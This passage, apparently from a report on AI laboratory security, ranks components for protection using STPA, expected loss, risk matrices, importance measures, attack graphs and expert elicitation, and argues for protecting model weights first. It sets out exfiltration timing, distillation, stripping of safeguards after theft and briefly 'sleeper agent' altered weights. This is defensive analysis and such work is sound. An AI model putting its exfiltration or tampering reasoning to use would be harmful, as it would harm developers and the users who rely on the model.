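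Compression creates another gap, because testing the original file would not reveal a change made while producing a compressed build. The laboratory can address this by allowing release engineers to publish only the exact file that evaluators have tested. The converter then becomes less critical for this harm, because an altered build would itself have to pass testing before release.

The most critical components are those that would let someone both make a change and hide it. For example, if one administrator's account can edit both the checkpoint store and the registry of fingerprints, an intruder who took it over could replace a model and its recorded fingerprint together. Giving control of the store and the registry to separate administrators would remove that single point of failure, provided that the same account system did not control both of their accounts.

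### How RAND used STPA to design a data centre

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, presented on 26 March 2026, Comer and Young (2026) describe how they applied STPA to an AI data centre that has to withstand attack by a nation-state. Steve Comer works at RAND, and William Young is the engineer who helped adapt STPA to security.

They started from the data centre's goals and the losses it had to avoid, and listed the steps of its work alongside a generic architecture. They then removed every step and feature they judged unnecessary. For what remained, they defined how each controller should behave and which constraints it had to meet. They repeated the process several times and examined the trade-offs in detail.

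Comer and Young's analysis led to five design decisions. The data centre would tolerate delays and run intermittently. Its software would be fixed, with no networking, and its equipment would be custom-built for one purpose. The design would also restrict the physical materials entering the site and keep very few people there. Comer and Young compare the result to a factory and see limited benefit in the usual approach of adding security controls to general-purpose equipment.

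These choices change which components are critical as well as how they rank. A data centre with no network connection has no remote-access gateway to protect, and fixed software means fewer updates through which someone could alter a system. The remaining routes then matter more, so inspecting incoming equipment is more critical at a site where physical delivery is one of the few ways in.

Comer and Young tell executives that agreeing on a strategy first can save money and time, which they sum up as "2 days vs 2 months". They also say the method settled security debates by considering them together with users' needs. These are the impressions of people who ran the exercise, with favourable comments from an executive. Comer and Young did not compare the design with one that another team produced by a different method. They acknowledge that the work needed subject-matter experts and that departing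 so far from the standard STPA process required a facilitator, so a laboratory without such people might get less from it.

A fuller design, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), followed on 4 August. It describes purpose-built sites for running finished models at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Like the March design, it has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the STPA work probably influenced it, although RAND's summary does not mention the method.

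RAND now says developers can build such sites with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. The claim covers running a finished model, which needs much less exchange with the outside world than developing one. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would make them impractical for many other uses.

### Shared dependencies and unlisted harms

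Working back from a harm produces a tree, and different people usually analyse different branches. A component that appears in several branches may look unimportant in each, even though its effect on the total risk can be large. If an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of altering a model and the checks independently have a 10 per cent chance of missing the change, the chance of an undetected alteration is 1 per cent. But if one account controls both the model and the checks, taking over that account could be enough, which could raise the chance to nearly 10 per cent.

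NIST's upward trace and MITRE's simulations can find such dependencies only if somebody has already mapped them. Kertzner and colleagues observe that often no single person or organisation fully understands what depends on an asset. Some dependencies also lie outside the laboratory. Two security tools from different vendors may use the same software library, or two backup sites may rent space from the same cloud company. An assessor can reduce the problem by asking suppliers what their products depend on and by disconnecting components in planned tests to see what else stops working. Neither measure would reveal every dependency, since suppliers may not know them all and disconnection tests find only failures of availability.

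Harms that nobody listed are harder to deal with. An assessor who listed only theft, as H.R. 3919 did, would never work back from an altered model and might leave the reference results almost unprotected. STPA would not correct this omission, because it starts from the listed losses.

One partial remedy is to work forwards as well, taking each item in the inventory and asking what an adversary could do by reading, altering or disabling it. This takes longer, but it can reveal a harm missing from the original list. Another partial remedy is to have people play the adversary. The Software Engineering Institute's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI* (2026) adds wargames to the security version of STPA. Players trying to win may think of aims that the defenders never considered, though they are also limited by what they can imagine.

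Even a complete list of harms would leave several components in the top class. A laboratory that wanted to prevent theft, sabotage and long outages might put its weights, account system and cooling controls all at Level I. It would still have to decide which to protect first, because the four levels don't rank components within the same level.

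## Ranking components with numbers

Risk analysts, reliability engineers and game theorists have developed several ways to rank components within the same top class. These methods measure different things, so a component can rank near the top by one and near the bottom by another.

### Expected loss

The most familiar calculation multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) presents threat, vulnerability and consequence as a working model of risk. One way to turn these into numbers is:

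expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm

A component's sensitivity is the harm a successful attack on it would do. Suppose a rival state has a 30 per cent chance of trying to steal a laboratory's weights in a given year, an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a theft would do 10,000 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 300 units a year. If criminals are certain to attack a neglected test server that year, with a 50 per cent chance of success, but a break-in would do only 20 units of harm, the expected loss is 10 units.

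The laboratory can also compare these figures with the cost of a defence. A measure that halved the chance of a successful theft would save 150 units a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that.

Probability is the least reliable number in such a ranking. Engineers can estimate how often a cooling pump fails by counting failures across thousands of similar pumps, but nobody has a comparable record for thefts of advanced models. A period without thefts is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a theft were 26 per cent a year, a laboratory would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

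The known history of attacks is also incomplete. RAND noted in its 2024 report that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on detected attacks would therefore be too low. RAND also warns against judging an attack's feasibility by its price. A way of breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for far less.

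Repeated attempts also raise the overall chance of success. If each operation has a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds.

Attacks, unlike pump failures, also depend on an attacker's choices. If the laboratory halves the chance of a successful theft, the rival state may decide that the weights are no longer worth the effort and try to steal the training recipe instead. The expected loss for the weights would then fall by more than half, while the expected loss for the recipe would rise even though nothing about the recipe had changed. When one component's defences improve, the assessor therefore has to recalculate the expected losses for the others.

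It is sometimes easier to work out how high a probability would have to be to change the ranking than to estimate it exactly. Suppose a long cooling failure would do 500 units of harm and has a 20 per cent chance each year, which gives an expected loss of 100 units a year. Theft of the model weights, at 10,000 units of harm, ranks higher if its probability is above 1 per cent a year. Experts who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is above 1 per cent.

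### Scores and risk matrices

Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 instead of estimating probabilities. These scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distances between steps. Multiplying them can therefore reverse the true ranking. For example, a component with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5 scores 10, while one with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3 scores 12. But if the first component's scores stand for a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 and the second's for a 30 per cent chance of losing 100, the expected losses are 100 and 30 respectively.

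A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such a grid can rank risks worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events tend to be less likely.

The example below uses a simple matrix in which a probability above 0.5 and a harm above 50 each count as high. A component is a medium risk if only one of the two is high, and a low risk if neither is.

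| Component | Chance of compromise | Harm | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 0.4 (low) | 40 (low) | Low | 16 |
| Test server | 0.7 (high) | 10 (low) | Medium | 7 |
| Unreleased weights | 0.1 (low) | 70 (high) | Medium | 7 |

The repository has the largest expected loss but the lowest rating. In each row, the probability and the harm (as a fraction of 100) add up to 0.8. Among components that fit this pattern, the matrix is wrong every time it rates one above another, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

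Laboratories are likely to have a negative correlation of this kind, because they best protect the components that would do the most harm if compromised, which makes those components less likely to be compromised. The effect on the ranking depends on the figures. If stealing the weights did 10,000 units of harm instead of 70, the matrix would correctly rank them above the repository. But it would still rank them equal to the test server, whose expected loss is less than a hundredth as large.

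Ranking errors can also occur when probability and harm are independent, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in a commentary on Cox's proof. Cox found that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because rating severity requires judgement when the consequences are uncertain. National and international standards had encouraged the use of matrices, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether using them improved decisions.

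Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. A laboratory could explain its judgements by writing a numerical range beside each level, such as "1 to 5 per cent a year" for a likelihood of 2. Readers could then see when two components in the same cell differ a hundredfold.

### How much a system depends on one part

Reliability engineers can measure dependence without considering how likely the component itself is to fail. The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed the measure in the late 1960s. A component's Birnbaum importance is the difference that its failure makes to the chance that the whole system works:

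I(x) = P(system works if x works) − P(system works if x has failed)

Suppose a laboratory can run its safety tests only if its account service, A, and at least one of two checkpoint stores, B and C, are working. The account service has a reliability of 0.99, each store has a reliability of 0.9, and all three fail independently.

- **Account service:** If A works, the tests can run unless both stores fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If A fails, they cannot run at all. Its importance is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99.
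- **Either store:** If B works, the tests need only A, so the chance is 0.99. If B fails, they need both A and C, and the chance is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The importance of B is 0.99 − 0.891 = 0.099, and C has the same score.

The tests depend ten times as much on the account service as on either store, but the account service isn't necessarily the better place to spend money. The probability that the tests can run is now 0.9801. Making the account service perfectly reliable would raise it to 0.99. Making one of the stores perfectly reliable would raise it by the same amount, because each store has ten times as much room for improvement as the account service.

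Assuming that parts fail independently is reasonable for worn-out disks, but an attacker may be able to disable both stores through the same flaw. If B and C always fail together, they act as one part with an importance of 0.99. An assessor who treated them as independent would score each at only 0.099.

The measure also applies to secrecy if "works" means "remains secret", but spare copies then have the opposite effect. Suppose a laboratory has two readable copies of its weights, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed and a separate 10 per cent chance of being stolen. Each copy has an importance of 0.1 for availability, because the laboratory loses the use of the weights only if both are destroyed. For confidentiality, the importance of each copy rises to 0.9, because a thief needs only one of them.

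### Components that are valuable together

A ranking based on separate sensitivities would put the encrypted weight file and its key at the bottom, because stealing either one alone does no harm, even though stealing both does 100 units. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can correct this. The assessor considers every order in which a thief could obtain the components and, for each component, averages the harm it adds when obtained.

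A thief can get one file and one key in two orders. In either order, the first item adds 0 to the harm and the second adds 100. Each item therefore has a Shapley value of 50, the average over the two orders, and the two values add up to the full harm.

Now suppose the laboratory has two copies of the encrypted file and one key. A thief could obtain these three items in six orders. The key completes a usable pair in four of them, and each copy does so in one, so the key's value is about 67 and each copy's is about 17. The key should rank higher because a thief needs the key but only one of the copies.

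Components with the same Shapley value may need different protection. Two unencrypted copies of the weights also have a value of 50 each, since whichever the thief gets first adds 100 and the other adds nothing. But securing one copy achieves little if the thief can reach the other, while securing either the encrypted file or its key prevents the whole loss. The assessor should therefore record which combinations cause harm as well as the averages.

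The method also requires someone to judge the harm from every possible combination of components, and twenty components have more than a million combinations. Assessors can reduce the work by grouping components that a thief would probably obtain together. The average also treats every order as equally likely, which is wrong if, for example, thousands of people can download the encrypted file but only two can use the key.

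### Attack graphs and unavoidable points

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real attack campaign typically combines several techniques, in sequence or in parallel. An attack graph maps these combinations. Each point is a level of access that an intruder might gain, and each line is a step that could lead from one point to another. Defenders look for points that every route to the target passes through, or for the smallest set of points whose protection would block every route.

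Suppose an intruder could enter a laboratory's network through a staff account, a supplier's account or an office device, with chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Once inside, the intruder can reach the weights only by compromising the account service, which has a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one successful entry is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 49.6 per cent, so the chance of reaching the weights is about 5.0 per cent.

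Halving the chance of compromising the account service reduces this to 2.5 per cent. Halving the chance of entry through staff accounts, the most likely way in, reduces it only to 3.9 per cent. The account service ranks first because securing it protects against all three ways in, including any that become easier later.

A route missing from the graph can make a point look unavoidable when it is not. Suppose the assessor forgot a backup store that does not use the account service and gives an intruder a separate 5 per cent chance of reaching the weights. The true starting risk is then about 9.7 per cent, and strengthening the account service reduces it to 7.4 per cent, a cut of about a quarter instead of a half. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one route to stealing weights, so forgotten copies are worth searching for before relying on the graph.

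The probabilities in an attack graph have the same weaknesses as those in an expected-loss calculation. The graph can still be useful without them, because an assessor can see where several routes share a point.

### Dividing protection when attackers react

A ranking orders components by importance but doesn't show what share of protection each should receive. Suppose a laboratory would lose 10 units if its first target were compromised and 6 if its second were. It has one unit of defence to divide between them, and an attack on a target that receives a share d succeeds with probability 1 − d. The attacker can see the defences, values the targets as the laboratory does, and attacks whichever offers the higher expected return.

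If the laboratory spends everything on the first target, the attacker takes the second and the laboratory loses 6. If it splits the defence equally, the attacker chooses the first target, and the expected loss is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The best division makes both targets equally attractive:

10 × (1 − d) = 6 × d

The solution is d = 0.625, so the first target gets 0.625 of the defence and the second gets 0.375. The expected loss is 3.75 whichever target the attacker chooses. A third target worth 1 unit would get no defence, because even unprotected it would be less attractive than the other two.

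This division remains useful if the laboratory has misjudged what the attacker wants. The figures 10 and 6 are the laboratory's own losses, so its expected loss is still 3.75 even if the attacker has a private reason to prefer the second target.

The result depends on the attacker being able to strike only one target. If the attacker could strike both, the expected losses would total 7.5 under this division, but only 6 if the first target had all the protection. In practice, spreading some protection across both targets usually makes sense even then, because the first few security measures on a neglected component tend to reduce risk more than another measure on a well-guarded one. The example leaves out these diminishing returns.

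A laboratory that works down a ranked list can also choose a poor combination of defences. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) found that two common principles for spending a security budget are inconsistent when the benefits of the measures are uncertain and correlated. One is to choose the set of measures with the greatest overall benefit, and the other is to rank the measures and buy from the top until the money runs out.

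Suppose a laboratory can afford two of three measures, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. The first two would each prevent 50 units of harm, but both rely on the same supplier's software, so they work or fail together. The third is independent and would prevent 45 units. Choosing the two highest-ranked measures gives an expected benefit of 80 units and a 20 per cent chance of preventing nothing. Choosing the first and third gives an expected benefit of 76 units but only a 4 per cent chance of preventing nothing. A laboratory that badly wants to avoid total failure would choose the first and third, even though the second ranks above the third.

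### How RAND collected expert judgements

When there are few records, the probabilities in these calculations have to come from experts. RAND has twice asked experts how feasible different attacks on AI laboratories are.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 routes that could help someone steal weights. It scores how feasible each route is for each of five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For the report, RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security; six government national security specialists; six security experts from industry; four independent AI experts who had worked at leading companies; and two specialists in insider threats.

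The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them provisional scores and asked for corrections, and later held workshops to discuss the scores in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded claims directly contradicted by evidence, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

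Each score represents the chance that one operation by the most capable kind of attacker in its class would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security, the lowest level. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. An assessor therefore can't read a score as the chance of a completed theft, or apply it unchanged to a laboratory with much better defences.

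The way RAND collected the scores may also have affected them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A score may therefore have gone unchallenged because everyone agreed with it or because few people considered it. Experts who saw provisional scores may also have given later answers closer to them.

Averaging experts' scores also hides how much they disagree. Four experts who all answer 3 have the same average as two who answer 1 and two who answer 5. RAND reports that opinions varied little on ordinary digital intrusions but widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence operations. Experts also agreed less about the two strongest attacker classes than about the three weaker ones, so the scores are least certain for states, the attackers that matter most to a laboratory with very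 capable models.

These disagreements could change the security level a measure was assigned to. If a measure protected against one route of attack, RAND assigned it to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route, then adjusted the levels with the experts' help. Raising a score from 1 to 2 could therefore move a measure down a level, but a change between scores that were already above 1, such as from 4 to 5, would make no difference.

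For their 2026 report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about 44 attack routes, 38 of them taken from the earlier framework. The experts received worksheets two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended, ten took part remotely in their own time, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts rated how feasible each attack was and how well defences would work against it.

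The researchers then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the two sets of ratings. If experts rated attackers' capability at 4 and mitigation strength at 2, for instance, the proposed security level would look too weak. A mitigation score well above the capability score would suggest the level was stricter than necessary. The researchers used these results to revise the levels.

In their methods chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe binary ratings that the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale, but in a later chapter they describe ratings from 1 to 5. The difference matters because a middling score from binary ratings would mean that the experts were divided, but if they rated attacks directly from 1 to 5, it could mean that they all thought the attack moderately feasible.

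The panel was also small for such a broad subject. It included three specialists in human intelligence attacks but only one in supply-chain attacks and one in AI research. Experts from traditional cybersecurity and from the intelligence community disagreed about whether advanced physical defences were worth the cost, so a different mix of experts might have produced different results.

The method of averaging experts' estimates can change the result. If one expert puts the annual chance of a theft at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent. The geometric average, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, is 1 per cent. The expected loss would be about five times as high with the first method. An assessor should keep the individual estimates and check whether the ranking of components changes with the method.

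Both exercises rated how feasible attacks are, but not how much harm they would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly leave it to each organisation to decide which insights are sensitive. The scores can therefore help a laboratory with the probability part of a ranking, but it has to make its own estimate of the harm.

### RAND's risk assessment tool

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in February, is a more practical aid. A user answers questions about an AI system and receives tailored advice on which security controls to adopt, such as encrypting files or restricting accounts. The guide covers AI systems of any type, so both a hospital with a diagnostic model and a leading AI laboratory could use it.

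The guide does estimate harm in one chapter, RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026). The chapter covers six common kinds of attack and rates the difficulty and consequences of each as low, moderate or high, with intermediate ratings where needed. A "high" consequence can be the exposure of personal data, a breach of regulations or the loss of operational control. A leak of customer records and the theft of a leading model's weights could both be rated high, although the second might do far more harm. Cox found that risk matrices lose detail in the same way.

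RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, putting those that could reduce the most risk first. The threats come from lists by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. For example, RAND matches five threats, including broken authentication and model theft, with the control of restricting a model's interface to authorised users.

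This kind of sum favours controls that address many threats. A control that addresses four threats weighted 2 each scores 8 and ranks above one that addresses a single threat weighted 6, even if the second would prevent the worst outcome. Two controls that address the same threats would also both score highly, although the second might add little once the first was in place. RAND presents its order as a starting point and notes that an organisation's own risks may differ.

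RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* divides its advice by stage of development. It starts with algorithms, computing power, data and people at the design stage, and lists safeguarding model weights as a goal of deployment. Controls for secure storage apply throughout, but a leading laboratory should treat its weights as a separate item much earlier, because valuable checkpoints exist long before deployment.

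The tool ranks controls, so a laboratory cannot use it to determine whether its model weights matter more than its training recipe. A laboratory that has already ranked its components could change the weights in the sum to reflect the attackers it expects, then use the list to find missing protections around the most sensitive components.

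## Model weights

A laboratory that has several components in the same top class needs a reason to protect one of them first. RAND gave a reason to put model weights first in 2024, when it explained why its report covered only them. A shorter version of the argument appears in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The argument has four premises, each of which needs qualification.

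### The case for protecting weights first

Producing a model's weights takes training data, improved algorithms and computing power, according to RAND, which puts the computing power for OpenAI's GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip running for a year). RAND also cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights of either model would have it without needing the data, algorithms or computing power to train it.

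A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. RAND names two other requirements, the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from their structure. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 for a billion.

The theft is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall a copy. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had "irreversibly leaked" by 2024. RAND cites press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

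Weights are easier to defend than most of a laboratory's other secrets. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or pass it on in conversation, which is why IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible". Most people who work with weights also don't need to read the whole file, so a laboratory can give them software that lets them use a model but not copy it. By contrast, many researchers and engineers have to know the architecture, and any of them could pass it on from memory.

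The first three premises are about how much harm a theft would do. The fourth is about how cheaply a laboratory can prevent a theft. Cheap prevention is a good reason to spend money on protecting weights, but it does not make them more sensitive. If the fourth premise were false, a theft would be just as harmful but harder to prevent.

### How long it takes to copy them

The protection that size gives is easy to calculate. If a file contains S bytes and a connection carries B bits per second, the shortest time in which the file can cross it is:

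t = 8S / B

The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. The table applies the formula to a short note and three sets of weights, assuming the connection carries nothing else.

| Item | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note describing a training method | 10 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.08 seconds |
| The K2 Team's largest finished model | 758 gigabytes | 1.7 hours | 70 days |
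| A one-terabyte model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Full checkpoint of the K2 Team's largest model | 5.3 terabytes | 11.8 hours | 491 days |

A good office connection can transfer a terabyte in an afternoon. Size therefore protects weights only where the outbound connection is slow, which is why RAND's SL4 limits how fast data can leave the weights' storage. Size gives almost no protection inside a data centre. One of the K2 Team's 400-gigabit network adapters could move a terabyte in 20 seconds, so an intruder who can reach the internal network could quickly copy the weights to a less guarded machine. A slow connection also doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a storage drive.

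A slow connection only delays the theft, so the laboratory still has to notice it before the transfer finishes. IAPS warns that Chinese state hacking groups have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or even years. An intruder with a one-megabit connection could take about 3.9 terabytes in a year. A quantised build that stores each weight in a quarter of the bits would also be faster to steal, reducing the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the 93 days to 23.

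The large size of model weights therefore helps protect them from theft only if the laboratory controls every route by which data can leave and monitors what passes through.

### Where the copies are

A thief needs only one readable copy, so the weights are only as safe as the worst-guarded copy. A widely used model has many copies. A fleet of 1,000 servers, each running the K2 Team's largest model in full, would hold 1,000 working copies. Training also leaves checkpoints in storage. Evaluators, researchers and the cloud companies that serve the model for its developer may also have copies.

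The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, has an appendix on protecting "unreleased model parameters". The measures in the appendix depend on where a copy of the parameters is and what is happening to it.

| Location of the copy | Main measures in the code |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint stores and backups | A secure register of every device and location; encryption with at least 256-bit security |
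| In transit between sites | Encryption throughout |
| Accelerator memory, during training or serving | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep its contents; confidential computing where appropriate |
| Data centres, including a partner's | Entry only for staff who need it; regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices |
| Tools that researchers and evaluators use | Access only for approved people and software, with a check at least every six months; limits on the rate of output |

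The appendix sensibly puts the register first, because a laboratory can't encrypt or monitor a copy it has forgotten. The working copies in accelerator memory are the hardest to protect, because the chip has to read the weights to run the model, and ordinary encryption can't protect them while it does. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from its administrators.

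In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which improvements to AI security mattered most. Confidential computing for weights, code and data came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. The participants ranked projects, not components, so the result doesn't show that weights matter more than other components, but it does suggest that the participants consider the current protection for running models inadequate.

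### Which models matter most

Some of a laboratory's model weights are more sensitive than others. Anyone with an account can already use a deployed model, so a thief gains only what the public interface withholds. Stealing an unreleased model gives an adversary something it could not have bought. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that attention to public products such as ChatGPT is misplaced, and that the theft of models still in testing or built for internal use is the greater danger.

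Models that can automate AI research deserve the highest rating. Most stolen models lose their value once the thief's own models catch up, but a model that does research helps the thief build the next one. If a stolen model doubled a rival's pace of research for eight months, the rival would complete 16 months of work in that time and would still be eight months ahead of its old schedule after the stolen model was obsolete.

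Versions of a model with few safeguards are also more sensitive than the public version, because a thief would not have to remove the safeguards. The EU code calls for developers to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as one trained only to be helpful, so that tests reveal what the model can do. It also calls for developers to consider the security risk this access creates.

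An unreleased model's extra sensitivity lasts only until its release. If the laboratory plans to launch it in three weeks, an adversary who steals it today gains three weeks of exclusive use, plus anything the public version will lack. Models that a laboratory plans to keep for its own research have no release date, which is another reason to rank them first.

### Copying a model through its answers

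Distillation is the most serious challenge to the first premise because it lets a rival without access to the weights acquire some of the capabilities a developer paid to develop.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about this. The companies allegedly used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions on customers' locations. DeepSeek allegedly targeted reasoning and other specialised abilities for its R1 and V3 models. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

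The size of a model's weights does not hinder copying the model from its answers. A billion tokens of answers is about 750 million words by RAND's rule of thumb, or four to five gigabytes of plain text. Sending that over a one-megabit-per-second connection would take about ten hours, compared with 93 days for a terabyte of weights. The service also sends answers to customers as part of its normal operation.

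China disputes the accusation of wrongdoing more than the claim that its companies distil American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The American agencies also call it legitimate and useful in research, but they accuse the companies of evading restrictions and breaking the terms of use to do it on an industrial scale.

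People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against its Claude models, but that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

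How much of the weights' value a rival can get through distillation affects how a laboratory should rank a deployed model. Suppose the weights are worth 100 units to a rival. Stealing them adds only 40 units if distillation already gives the rival 60, but 90 if distillation gives it 10. An assessor who believes the advisory should lower the rating for deployed weights and raise the ratings for the public interface and the systems that detect suspicious customers.

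Distillation is still a poor substitute for theft. The developer can close accounts and limit customers' queries. The rival gets only the answers that the model's filters let through, and must pay for its own training run. A thief with the weights has none of these problems and can generate as much training text as their chips allow. A rival also cannot distil a model that has no public interface. The objection therefore considerably weakens the case for deployed models but barely affects the case for unreleased ones.

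### Running a stolen model

The second premise, that a thief needs little more than the file, holds better for some uses than others. A criminal group could rent or buy a server with eight modern GPUs, which would be enough to run the K2 Team's largest model. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as automated researchers, takes a large data centre. A country short of accelerators would therefore get much less from a stolen model than the model's developer does.

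Running costs also matter more now than when RAND wrote its report. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have improved results by letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Someone who stole the weights would need to supply that computing power too to get the same results. RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens does not account for how many tokens a hard problem needs.

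There are two good replies. First, a thief can shrink the model. The Cipher Brief points out that DeepSeek has already transferred reasoning abilities from its large R1 model to smaller ones, and that a state could do the same with a stolen model to get around limits on its supply of chips. The smaller models would probably be weaker than the original, so they would only partly make up for the shortage of chips.

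The other reply is that some of the worst uses need very little hardware. Somebody who wants help with a weapon or with breaking into a network may need only one copy of a model, provided that it will cooperate. Here the loss of safeguards matters more than the number of chips. The EU code gives examples of safety measures, and most of those that work at the time of use would not survive a theft:

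| Safety measure | Effect of a theft |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data | Survives, unless the thief trains the model further on such material |
| Training the model to refuse some requests | Remains in the weights at first, but the thief can try to train it away |
| Filtering and monitoring questions and answers | Lost, since this happens on the developer's servers |
| Limiting access to approved users | Lost |

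A developer that relies heavily on filters and account checks to make a dangerous model acceptable should therefore rate its weights as more sensitive than a developer whose model never learned the dangerous material. The same point partly answers the objection from distillation. A distilled model lacks the developer's filters too, but its makers had to train it on answers that had already passed through them.

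The shortage of accelerators limits how much economic or military advantage a rival state could gain from model weights, which makes the weights less sensitive than the premise alone suggests. The shortage hardly limits small-scale misuse.

### How quickly the advantage fades

A thief can keep stolen weights indefinitely, but they give almost no advantage once an equally capable model is free to download. The best downloadable models trail the leading closed models by only some months. If the delay is eight months, a thief who takes a model on the day it is finished gets eight months of advantage, while one who takes it six months later gets two, so the sensitivity of the weights has fallen by three-quarters.

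The EU code includes a version of this reasoning. Developers do not have to apply its security commitment to a model that is less capable than another whose parameters the public can already download. For other models, the commitment lasts until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

This rule is sensible for theft but can be difficult to apply. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that a model may do very well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. A closed model could be worse than a downloadable one at most things but better at designing proteins. An assessor should compare the abilities that could cause harm, because an average score might hide a difference in one of them.

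The model's declining value is also less reassuring if an intruder has lasting access, because they can take each new model as the laboratory finishes it. And eight months may be long enough to cause the harm that the laboratory fears most. The estimate assumes a steady monthly benefit, which is a better assumption for a commercial rival than for somebody who needs the model for one attack.

Because of this decay, a laboratory can lower the protection of old weights on a schedule, after checking what the public can download by then, and use the effort saved to protect its newest models. Without such a schedule, the number of files under the strictest controls would keep growing.

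### Altered weights

All four premises concern theft, and RAND's report does not cover integrity, although it acknowledges that integrity is important. But altered weights can harm everyone who uses the model afterwards. The Cipher Brief raises concerns about "sleeper agent" models being used in defence or critical infrastructure, because tests do not reveal their planted behaviour.

Any readable copy of the weights is equally useful to a thief, but the effect of altering a copy depends on how many users rely on it. Changing the weights in one of 1,000 serving machines would affect about 0.1 per cent of requests, while changing the master file that all of them load would affect every request.

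The size of a model's weights file does not protect it from tampering. An intruder can alter the file without copying it out of the building, so a slow connection would not delay the change. The useful defences are to restrict who can write to the master file and to check the file against its approved fingerprint every time a server loads it. Neither protects against changes introduced earlier through poisoned training data.

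Engineers who discover an alteration can load a clean copy within hours, but they can't undo what the altered model has already done. The harm therefore depends mostly on how long the alteration goes unnoticed. If thousands of organisations rely on the model, or if it writes code for its own successors, an alteration that goes unnoticed for a few months could do as much harm as theft of the weights.

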